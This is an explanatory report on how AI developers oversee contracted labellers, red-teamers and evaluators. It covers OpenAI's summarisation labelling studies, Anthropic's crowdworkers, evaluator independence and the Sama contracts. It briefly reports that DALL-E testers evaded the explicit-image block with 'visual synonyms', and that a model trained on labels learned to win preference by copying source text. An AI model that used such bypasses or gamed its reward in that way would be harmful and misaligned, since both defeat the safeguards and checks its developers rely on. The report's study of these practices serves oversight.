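# Whether contracted red-teamers and evaluators give AI developers less oversight than in-house staff

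## Who tests and labels AI models, and what oversight means

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, rely heavily on people they do not employ. These people write and grade the examples a model learns from, attack the model to find faults, and measure what it can do. Some work for specialist firms, some are freelancers who pick up tasks on a website, and a few belong to non-profit research groups. The developer has to control their work at a distance, and it is not obvious whether it controls that work less well than the work of its own staff.

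Labelling means marking, ranking or writing the examples from which a developer trains or grades a model. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a labeller reads a question and two answers, and picks the better one. For example, the labeller might compare two explanations of a mortgage for a first-time buyer, one accurate but dense and the other clear but wrong about a fee. The developer gathers many such choices, trains a second model to predict them, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly.

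Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly to find its faults. The practice began in military planning and came to AI through cybersecurity. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found they could get around its block on sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", harmless things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

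An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do, and it often grows out of red-teaming. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones red-teamers had used to find weak spots. An automatic classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused or adequately rewritten each forbidden request. Unlike improvised red-teaming, a test like this is easy to repeat on every new version.

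### Who does the work, and why developers go outside

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) sort red-teamers by their pay, the expertise they need and their relationship to the organisation running the red-teaming. Some are security analysts, doctors and other specialists whom a company employs or contracts for their expertise. Outsourcing firms supply workers who follow set guidelines for an hourly or per-task wage. Gig workers on sites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific take individual tasks, often starting with little expertise, though they can build it up. Volunteers are unpaid, like the members of the public who took part in an open challenge at the DEF CON security conference in 2023.

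Zhang and colleagues offer this scheme in a short essay that gives no headcounts. It separates people more by skill than by legal status, so an in-house toxicologist and one on a three-month contract fall at the same end of it.

Labelling draws on much the same range of people. Employees of one company did all the checking and editing for *SupChain-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on supply-chain management, because they knew the business first-hand. Large developers also buy labelling from vendors. Some vendors are outsourcing firms with their own staff and offices. Others are platforms, such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which recruit coders, lawyers and journalists as freelancers and give them tasks on behalf of AI companies. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes these platforms as labour middlemen. Evaluation also has specialist vendors, such as the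 security firm Irregular, and independent evaluators, such as METR, a non-profit that measures what the most capable models can do. Independent evaluators are outside bodies whose job is to reach their own conclusions about a model, whether or not the developer pays them.

AI developers use contractors in large part because they need many workers quickly. A freelance communications expert told Bianet that soon after she joined a leading laboratory's project through a platform, the project's workforce tripled and the client cut the time allowed for each task. Her account is weak evidence about the whole industry, but few personnel departments could hire that quickly. Price presumably matters too.

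Another reason to use outside testers is that they have specialist knowledge a developer's staff may lack. OpenAI brought in scientists to test how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments, and Ahmad and colleagues also mention law, medicine and regional politics as fields in which outsiders know things that OpenAI's staff do not. They add that the right mix of testers varies with the languages people speak and the places they live. Their final reason is that a company that alone judges its own product has a conflict of interest, real or perceived, which independent experts reduce. This is OpenAI's own account of its practice, and it acknowledges the risks. Testers see unreleased models, which can give them a head start in their own research or business, and what they learn about breaking a model could help someone else misuse it. Where intellectual property or legal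 exposure makes outside testing impractical, Ahmad and colleagues suggest using an internal team.

Secrecy also affects which outsiders a developer picks. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) cites research and industry reports in which companies with proprietary models avoid open marketplaces to protect confidential data. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) records a similar move from crowdsourcing to third-party vendors, "ostensibly for better quality control". Developers have thus already chosen among kinds of contractor partly by how much control they expected to keep.

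### Inspection, direction and correction

Oversight is a developer's power to inspect, direct and correct a piece of work. Inspecting means seeing how people do the work and what they produce. Directing means setting the instructions, and changing or stopping the work while it is under way. Correcting means tracing a fault to its source afterwards and fixing the result.

A vendor supplied the labellers for *SAM 3* (2025), a Meta model that outlines every object in a picture matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", but Meta still had a good deal of oversight. The labellers worked in Meta's own software. Meta's researchers checked both the labellers and the vendor's quality team, met the vendor weekly, kept a spreadsheet of rulings on doubtful cases, and rewrote the guidelines as new cases came up. The vendor gave individual labellers feedback, and repeat errors fell.

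Small changes to this arrangement would have left Meta with some of these powers but not others. If the vendor had written the guidelines and counted a bus's reflection in a shop window as a bus, the researchers could have seen the mistake repeatedly on their own screens but would have had no authority to change the rule until the batch came in. They would have had inspection without direction. If Meta had written the rules but the vendor had used its own software and sent back only finished outlines, Meta would have had direction but no way to see whether a labeller had studied each picture or approved a hundred in a minute. If the files hadn't recorded who drew each outline, the researchers could have spotted a bad one and tightened the rule for next time, but they couldn't have found the rest of that person's work. A developer can lack correction in this way even when its inspection and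 direction are both sound.

Labelling errors are harder to correct once the labels go into training. Liu and colleagues point out that developers mix data from many sources, human and machine, so they cannot tell from the finished model's performance which labeller was careless.

One lever stayed out of Meta's hands even in the real arrangement: the vendor set the labellers' wages.

### The principal-agent problem

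Economists describe the problems that arise when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for it. The agent knows things the principal does not, such as its own competence, and can act unobserved, for example by working less hard. When their interests differ, the agent can pursue its own instead of the principal's.

Liu and colleagues apply this to preference labelling. In one version of their model a labeller pays attention with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. If an attentive person would prefer the first answer with probability r, the labeller picks it with probability

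θr + (1 − θ)/2.

On a fairly clear pair, where an attentive labeller would pick the first answer 90 per cent of the time (r = 0.9), a labeller who pays attention half the time and otherwise guesses at random will pick it 70 per cent of the time. A fully attentive labeller would do the same on a pair that divides opinion 70 to 30, so the company cannot tell inattention from honest disagreement from the choices alone.

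One proposed remedy is the golden question, an item that looks like the others but whose answer the company is sure of. The company pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the labeller's answers to these items pass a statistical test. In experiments on Prolific, golden questions detected careless work better than the attention checks common in surveys. Checking more items helps less than it would in an ordinary test, because the labeller chooses how hard to work with the test in mind. An ordinary test improves exponentially with the number of items checked, n, while the rate here is only of the order of 1/√(n log n).

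The problem gets worse when labellers have AI help. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, consider a worker who checks suggestions from an assistant that errs with probability p. If the assistant is wrong once in a hundred times, a worker who approves everything unread is 99 per cent accurate, and perfect diligence adds only one percentage point. Pay in proportion to accuracy therefore rewards diligence very little. To sustain any given level of effort, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, so the minimum doubles when the assistant's error rate halves. More sophisticated accuracy-based formulas slow this growth but do not stop it.

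Planting errors does work, in theory. The developer makes the assistant fail on purpose in a small fraction of tasks and pays labellers a bonus for catching the failures. Their effort then depends on the size of the bonus and the number of planted errors, rather than on how good the assistant is. The developer must control the assistant to do this. If labellers are quietly consulting another chatbot, the developer can only look for items that chatbots tend to get wrong, which Yin and colleagues consider second best because it may skew the data.

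Neither model depends on the worker being an outsider. An employer and employee are a standard example of a principal and agent, and a salaried labeller can assign labels at random as easily as a freelancer can. Employment could still change the quantities in the equations. Someone who hopes for promotion has more to lose from a failed check, and an employer who owns the computers can check more often and more cheaply. These advantages are matters of degree, and a developer can get some of them from a vendor by contract, as Meta did when it kept the work in its own software.

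Outsourcing adds a new oversight problem when the developer hires a vendor that hires the workers, because the developer also cannot observe how the vendor treats them. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (2025) models this with a principal, an intermediary and a set of agents, where the intermediary's hidden action is its whole scheme for choosing and paying the agents. A vendor that keeps whatever it does not pay out has a motive to pay badly, and the developer sees only the labels. Adding a subcontractor creates the same problem one level down. *Optimal Dynamic Contracts for a Large-Scale Principal-Agent Hierarchy* (2015) analyses a chain in which each party is principal to the next and can reward it only on a noisy signal of its output, not on its actions.

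Contracting out the work may not reduce oversight if the developer checks the contractor. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), a principal with two agents spends less by watching one and having that one watch the other than by watching both directly. Labelling firms offer something like this service. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project on training chatbots to be both helpful and harmless, a vendor's quality team reviewed each batch of crowdworkers' labels before the researchers evaluated it again. The saving in the model, however, depends on the principal checking the agent it can most easily watch. A developer that never inspects its vendor doesn't meet that condition, and meeting it is harder still when the vendor passes the work to a firm the developer has never heard of. Where the industry is as secretive as *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found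 it, a longer chain of contractors probably means less oversight.

### Oversight and independence

More oversight of a labeller is nearly always better for the developer. Oversight of an independent evaluator is different, because the public, regulators and other companies want to rely on its reports. If the developer chooses the questions, decides which staff the evaluator may talk to and edits the result, a favourable report is little better evidence than the developer's own word.

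In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside groups would work inside the company as assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees at all. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that no standards for such work yet exist. Even by OpenAI's account, the company influences what the assessors hear, so readers should give a clean report less weight.

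Business ties can also compromise an evaluator, even if the developer gives it no instructions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes independence as holding no equity in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly and runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This arrangement seems to conflict with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

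An evaluator can be independent even if the developer monitors its work. A company that lends out a powerful unreleased model has good reason to inspect the evaluation environment (the computers and network on which the test runs) and to read the transcripts (the stored records of what the model wrote and did). It can also ask the evaluator to correct a factual error, provided the change is recorded. For example, METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated one, with an appendix setting out the differences.

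## How OpenAI checked contracted labellers' judgments of summaries

OpenAI paid contractors to judge machine-written summaries in 2019 and again in 2020, and both times its researchers reported how often the contractors agreed with them. The task was similar and the labelling firm Scale AI supplied people for both projects, but OpenAI managed the work very differently the second time, with tighter oversight.

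### Labels bought through Scale AI in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write text that people preferred. In two of the four tasks, the model wrote continuations of fiction that were meant to have a happy tone or vivid physical detail. In the other two, it summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, or Reddit posts that included the poster's own summary. Each time, a labeller picked the best of four versions.

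The researchers gave Scale a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. After that they dealt mainly with Scale's software, which took in a text with four candidate summaries and returned the number of the preferred one. Scale ran the quality control by teaching the task to a few trusted labellers and collecting items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these benchmark items into the freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

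Scale also had to work fast, because OpenAI collected labels while the model was still training and wanted judgments of its latest output. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used in training. The researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a run had finished.

To measure quality, Scale gave 5 per cent of the items to five different labellers, and two of the researchers later judged 100 of these items themselves. Random guessing would produce a match 25 per cent of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, two researchers made the same choice 61 per cent of the time, two labellers 46 per cent, and a researcher and a labeller only 38 per cent. For happy continuations the figures were 62, 38 and 44 per cent. (The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 per cent as the researchers' agreement with labellers, but its appendix,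 which lists every pairing, gives those as the rates between one labeller and another.)

### What the 2019 model learned

After training on 60,000 labels, the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of the posts and 84 per cent of the articles. They slightly preferred an even cruder method, which was to copy the first three sentences of the source.

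OpenAI was partly responsible for the copying. Its instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copying whole sentences is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked samples of summaries, the copying model's were accurate in 26 of 30 cases for Reddit posts and 29 of 30 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

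Accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do, and admitted that they had failed to detect and penalise this shortcut. Consistent with this suspicion, labellers agreed with one another on Reddit posts more often than they agreed with the researchers, though the margins of error are wide enough that the gap could be due to chance.

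A separate failure in the same project came from a programming error, not careless labelling. The error reversed the reward, so the model was trained to produce whatever labellers rated worst. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had ended. The labellers were presumably the only people reading the output that night, and they had no way to halt the training. The researchers suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it.

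### Closer management in 2020

The following year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used the Reddit posts again, with larger models (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). This time labellers chose between two summaries. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge.

OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a small group of labellers and talked through disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

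Labellers worked on a website that OpenAI had built. Before seeing the original post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which brought out ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. The labeller then used a nine-point scale to mark which summary they preferred and how confident they were. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls, and fired the labellers who performed worst.

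Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent (±2 points) of the comparisons that both had judged, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73 per cent (±4). Guessing would give 50 per cent. Across the whole training set, estimated agreement between labellers and researchers was about 73 per cent, ranging from 65 per cent for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to 85 per cent for the best on the easiest.

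Stiennon and colleagues credit two changes. They collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them, and they kept up what they call a hands-on relationship with the labellers. They did not test the changes separately, and they also used larger models and altered the training method. The training method does not directly affect how often people agree, but the summaries they compare do, and those had changed too.

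On news articles, the 2020 labellers again preferred the first three sentences to the published summaries, so the researchers read a sample of their judgments and explanations and concluded that the judgments were reasonable. In 20 of 143 cases, the labellers had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the published summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. This partly excuses the 2019 labellers, who had preferred copied text to summaries from the same source.

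The closer management cost thousands of hours of labellers' time and, as the paper puts it, "significant researcher time".

### Written guides and entry tests

The 2020 project used most of the standard checks on labelling, which start with a written guide. The guide for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), was much fuller than the 2019 project's. In it, OpenAI defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers with examples, and told labellers to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. OpenAI amended the guide whenever it proved confusing. It told labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. A labeller could therefore follow the instructions at both stages and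 prefer different answers.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers much less direction than OpenAI gave its labellers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of views would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset.

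An entry test selects the labellers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI scored candidates on four things:

- how often they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example toxic, sexual or political;
- how often their rankings of model answers matched the researchers' rankings;
- how well they wrote answers to delicate requests;
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

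OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. The rough pass marks were 75 per cent agreement with the researchers on flagging sensitive text and on ranking model outputs, and 6 out of 7 for written responses to sensitive prompts. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without a test, and had them judge the finished models. The screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3 per cent. The test may still have picked people who were better at spotting offensive material, which was its main purpose, but it evidently did not make the group more consistent.

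In Bai and colleagues' study, about 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced some 80 per cent of the data. Anthropic judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not select any of them for agreement. When its researchers later compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers' on about 320 items, the two groups agreed about 63 per cent of the time. The researchers called this poor, but suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

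*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) attributes the choice to Anthropic's view of what labels are for. If each label is evidence about which answer is better, a developer should want thoughtful judges and can tolerate disagreement among them. On that view 63 per cent is less alarming than it looks, although the developer still has to find out whether the judges disagree because they thought carefully or because they rushed.

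### Planted items

Scale's benchmark items were a version of the golden questions described earlier, with answers supplied by trusted labellers. Scale built them from the output of the original, untrained model, so at first they looked like the other items. As training changed the model's style, a freelancer could in principle recognise the benchmark items and take more care over them. Collecting labels in batches would make this easier to fix, because a developer could write new benchmark items from the current model's output before each batch.

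Items with known answers are also hard to find. Two people can sensibly prefer different summaries, so, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, preference labelling has no correct label against which to check each item. Scale therefore used only items on which its trusted labellers agreed. Those are probably easier than average, so a worker could pass every one and still guess on the close comparisons that make up much of the job.

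Labellers can beat planted items more easily when they give scores. Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 before they settled on a choice among four options. When most of the scores were 7s and 8s, simple strategies could fool the filter, and a labeller who always answered 7 would presumably look much like a careful one.

### Duplicate labelling and Cohen's kappa

Duplicate labelling means giving the same item to several people and counting how often they agree. The agreement rate is easy to understand but depends on how many options there are, which makes the 2019 and 2020 figures hard to compare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

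κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two labellers choose between two answers and agree 75 per cent of the time, when they would agree 50 per cent of the time by guessing. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, so their agreement is halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

Chance agreement can be much higher than 50 per cent. If two people check posts for rare harmful content and each flags 5 per cent at random, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of posts because both leave most posts unflagged, but their kappa will be zero.

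The table applies the formula to the published rates, assuming that random guesses would match one time in four in 2019 and one time in two in the later projects.

| Project | Who is compared | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researcher and labeller | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researcher and labeller | 77% | 0.54 |
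| | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, varied requests | Two screened labellers | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened labellers | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues, conversations | Researcher and crowdworker | about 63% | 0.26 |

After correcting for chance, the researchers agreed with one another about equally well in 2019 and 2020, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. The labellers' agreement with them, measured by kappa, rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Kappa does not make a choice among four options fully comparable with a choice between two, and the 2019 figures come from only 100 items, but neither problem easily explains so large a rise.

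Collecting several labels for each item can also improve the data. In 2020 the majority choice of three labellers matched the researchers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for one labeller on the same items. OpenAI still collected a single label for most items so that it could cover more of them. Only 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which was enough to compare labellers but left most judgments without a second opinion.

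### Audit samples and feedback

In an audit, someone the developer trusts checks part of a finished batch. If they check a random share *f* of the items, each faulty item goes unchecked with probability 1 − *f*, so the audit misses all *k* faulty items with a probability of about (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A 5 per cent audit would miss every faulty item about 8 per cent of the time if there were 50 of them, and about 60 per cent of the time if there were 10.

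This assumes that the checker recognises every fault. If the checker notices only half of them, the chance of missing all 50 rises to about 28 per cent. The audit also leaves most of the faults in place, because checking 5 per cent of the items finds only two or three of the 50 bad ones on average.

Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) report in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that people usually choose the size of samples for checking annotations without justification and make them too small to give precise results. For example, if an audit finds 2 errors in 50 items, the estimated error rate is 4 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 per cent. They recommend calculating the necessary sample size beforehand. They also suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which the buyer sets how many errors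 a sample may contain, then accepts or rejects the whole batch. This can cut the number of checks by up to half with the same statistical guarantee. It would suit a developer that buys labels by the batch and mainly needs to know whether to send one back.

The last standard check is feedback. In 2020 the researchers showed labellers the items on which they had disagreed with others. They also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standards people apply, by including comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches. A change in how often labellers preferred one source would have suggested drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

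Feedback brings labellers' judgments closer to the researchers', which is useful only if the researchers are right. Stiennon and colleagues used their own judgment to define a good summary, which is reasonable for Reddit posts. They warned that researchers' labels probably shouldn't be the standard where people disagree about how a model should behave.

### What agreement leaves out

If two labellers are each right 85 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 75 per cent of two-way choices. They will also agree at least that often if both use the same bad shortcut, as some of the 2019 labellers may have done with copying, or if both paste the question into the same chatbot. A developer can't use the agreement rate alone to tell which of these happened.

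Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Comparing the crowdworkers' judgments with each other would not have exposed this error if most of them made it, but clicking the links would have.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form a judgment only when asked for one, especially about values, so labellers may have no settled opinions to agree about. They found systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The study does not show which set of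 verdicts is correct.

Filtering out the workers who agreed least with others made less difference to OpenAI's summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that it did not make the model trained on the labels any more accurate. People may have firmer views about a summary of a Reddit post than about harm, so agreement checks may work worst for the safety judgments that developers care most about.

### Using models to check people

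Developers can also compare labellers with a model. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, had 468 Prolific workers score 900 answers, with about five scoring each. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score more closely than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3 and thought the workers might have lacked knowledge or time.

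The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the model was compared with the full average, which is steadier than an average with one person left out, and because the researchers' inspection was informal. Still, a model can average out individual mistakes, and Anthropic had seen a hint of the same result in 2022, when its largest preference model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with its researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

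A developer can run a model over every label instead of a 5 per cent sample, without needing a vendor's permission. But the audit formula assumes that each fault is caught or missed independently, and a model that misses one kind of error will probably miss it every time. For example, Anthropic's preference model confidently rated a polished but inaccurate account of American presidential elections above an honest "I don't know". Checking every label with such a model could make a developer more confident in the labels without giving it better information about them.

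### In-house and contracted labellers compared

A limited search found no study that gave the same items, instructions and checks to a developer's own employees and to contracted labellers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates the consistency of crowdsourcing as variable and that of expert annotation as high, but it gives no measurements. It also groups in-house staff with outside specialists, so even if its ratings are right, they may reflect expertise more than who employs the annotators.

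The closest available evidence is OpenAI's comparison of its researchers with its labellers. In 2019 the researchers agreed with one another far more often than the labellers agreed with them, with a gap of 23 percentage points on Reddit summaries. By 2020 that gap had disappeared, although the labellers were still contractors, some of them from the same vendor. This is fairly good evidence that contracted labellers can match in-house researchers on a well-defined task when the developer trains them and checks their work closely.

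This comparison is weaker evidence about in-house labelling in general. The researchers had designed the task, which gave them an advantage over a salaried labeller hired to do it. They also judged far fewer summaries than the contractors did, and nobody knows how consistent they would have been after a month of full-time labelling.

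## Harmful content labelled by Sama for OpenAI

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco vendor that employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data for technology companies. The passages dealt with violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, some in graphic detail. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a detector for such text. The detector later became part of ChatGPT, and the work also helped OpenAI remove toxic material from its training data.

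The main account of the project is Perrigo's (2023) TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from OpenAI and Sama, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees, who spoke anonymously. In their replies to him, the companies disputed some of what the workers said and gave different accounts of one batch of images.

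### The order and the workforce

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama put around three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were junior labellers, and more senior colleagues called quality analysts checked their work. OpenAI thus left the first check of the labels to Sama, and Perrigo does not report whether OpenAI also checked them.

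OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Perrigo calculated that the workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 and said its fee also covered buildings, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. As in the economists' models of intermediaries, OpenAI could not see how Sama divided the money.

Three employees said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the figure was 70. The difference matters for both the workers and the quality of the labels. A labeller has about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long and would take most people at least four minutes to read.

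OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, but it could have worked out the pace from the hours it paid for and the number of passages it got back. The public figures allow only a rough estimate. OpenAI put the value of the contracts at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, that would produce about 93,000 labels; at 150 to 250, it would produce 200,000 to 330,000. TIME reported that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But several people may have labelled each passage, and the billed hours may have included the analysts' time, so these estimates do not settle the dispute over the pace.

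### How questions and complaints travelled

Labellers could put questions to OpenAI's researchers. In early March 2022, one labeller asked whether to label as sexual violence a story in which a rape victim later seems to take part willingly. The document Perrigo saw records no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. If no answer came, OpenAI failed to give direction on this question. Labellers would have had to guess, and two careful people could have guessed differently.

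The timing weakens this evidence. Sama's chief executive had told senior colleagues about two weeks earlier that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI, so the project was already closing when the question was asked. The evidence doesn't show how quickly researchers replied in December or January.

Complaints about working conditions seem not to have gone beyond Sama. All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally. They were entitled to see counsellors but said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that its therapists saw people individually as well as in groups, and were available at any time.

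OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision. It said its "previous understanding" was that workers had individual counselling, could refuse tasks without penalty and had limited exposure to explicit material. The wording suggests that OpenAI had accepted Sama's assurances without checking them. If the workers' account is right, OpenAI failed to inspect conditions that a few private conversations with labellers would probably have revealed.

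### The 1,400 images

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a separate project, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. OpenAI paid $787.50 for a sample of 1,400 images, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed the images by OpenAI's internal codes. C4 meant child sexual abuse, C3 included bestiality, rape and sexual slavery, and V3 covered graphic depictions of death, violence or serious injury. OpenAI did not explain what it wanted the images for, beyond saying that labelling harmful images was necessary to make its tools safer.

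According to Sama, the agreement did not mention illegal content, and OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to some illegal categories only after work had started. OpenAI said it had never intended anyone to collect C4 images, its filters did not need them, and it told its own employees to avoid them. It blamed a miscommunication, which it said it cleared up as soon as Sama reported the problem.

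Both statements could be true. OpenAI might have sent its full list of codes so that Sama could sort images consistently, and Sama's staff might have read the list as an order for examples of each. Alternatively, someone at OpenAI may have asked for material that the company forbade. Neither company has published the instructions, so outsiders can't tell which happened. In either case, OpenAI failed to direct the work properly, because a rule it gave its own employees did not reach the people gathering the images. Sama's controls failed too. It said that the staff who handled the client had not put the request through the proper channels, and that it had since dismissed people.

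OpenAI's replies about what it had received are hard to reconcile. It first confirmed that the 1,400 images included C4 material. It later said that it had not opened or viewed "the content in question", so it could not confirm whether any of the images were C4. In its first reply, OpenAI may have been repeating the labels on the batch. It is also unclear whether OpenAI left the whole batch unopened or only the C4 images.

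There are good legal and human reasons not to open a file marked as child abuse, but OpenAI's decision not to do so left it dependent on Sama's sorting in the category where a mistake would do most harm. OpenAI could inspect the batch only by reading its labels, so a wrongly labelled image might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI says it clarified the instruction, but in the statements Perrigo quotes, it does not explain what it did with the files.

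Employees of the vendor, Sama, caught the error. The East African team took its concerns to Sama's executives, who stopped the pilot and told OpenAI.

### Why the work ended early

Sama said it cancelled all its work for OpenAI because of the images, but managers told employees the reason was a TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. The investigation, published on 14 February 2022, reported that moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior staff that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The dates are consistent with both explanations, and embarrassment over the Facebook material would have given Sama more reason to drop OpenAI's.

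Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months earlier than planned. Most of the workers moved to other projects and no longer received the bonus of about $70 a month for handling explicit material, while some lost their jobs. One employee recalled telling managers that staff relied on the work to provide for their families.

OpenAI could not have kept the team together because it did not employ its members. Employees can also resign, but they rarely all leave at once on someone else's instruction.

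### Records, staff knowledge and liability after Sama's liquidation

In January 2023 Sama announced it would give up all work with sensitive content, including its $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook. It continued to label data for Meta, Facebook's parent company. In April 2026 Sama said it would lay off 1,108 people because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Meta ended the contract after journalists investigated footage from its smart glasses. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) lists bathroom visits, bank card details and pornography among the things Sama's labellers reportedly had to view. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*.

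*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 9 November 2026) reported that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. The lawsuits are probably not the only cause. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* describes Meta as the client the Nairobi office depended on, with no other client waiting to take on its staff.

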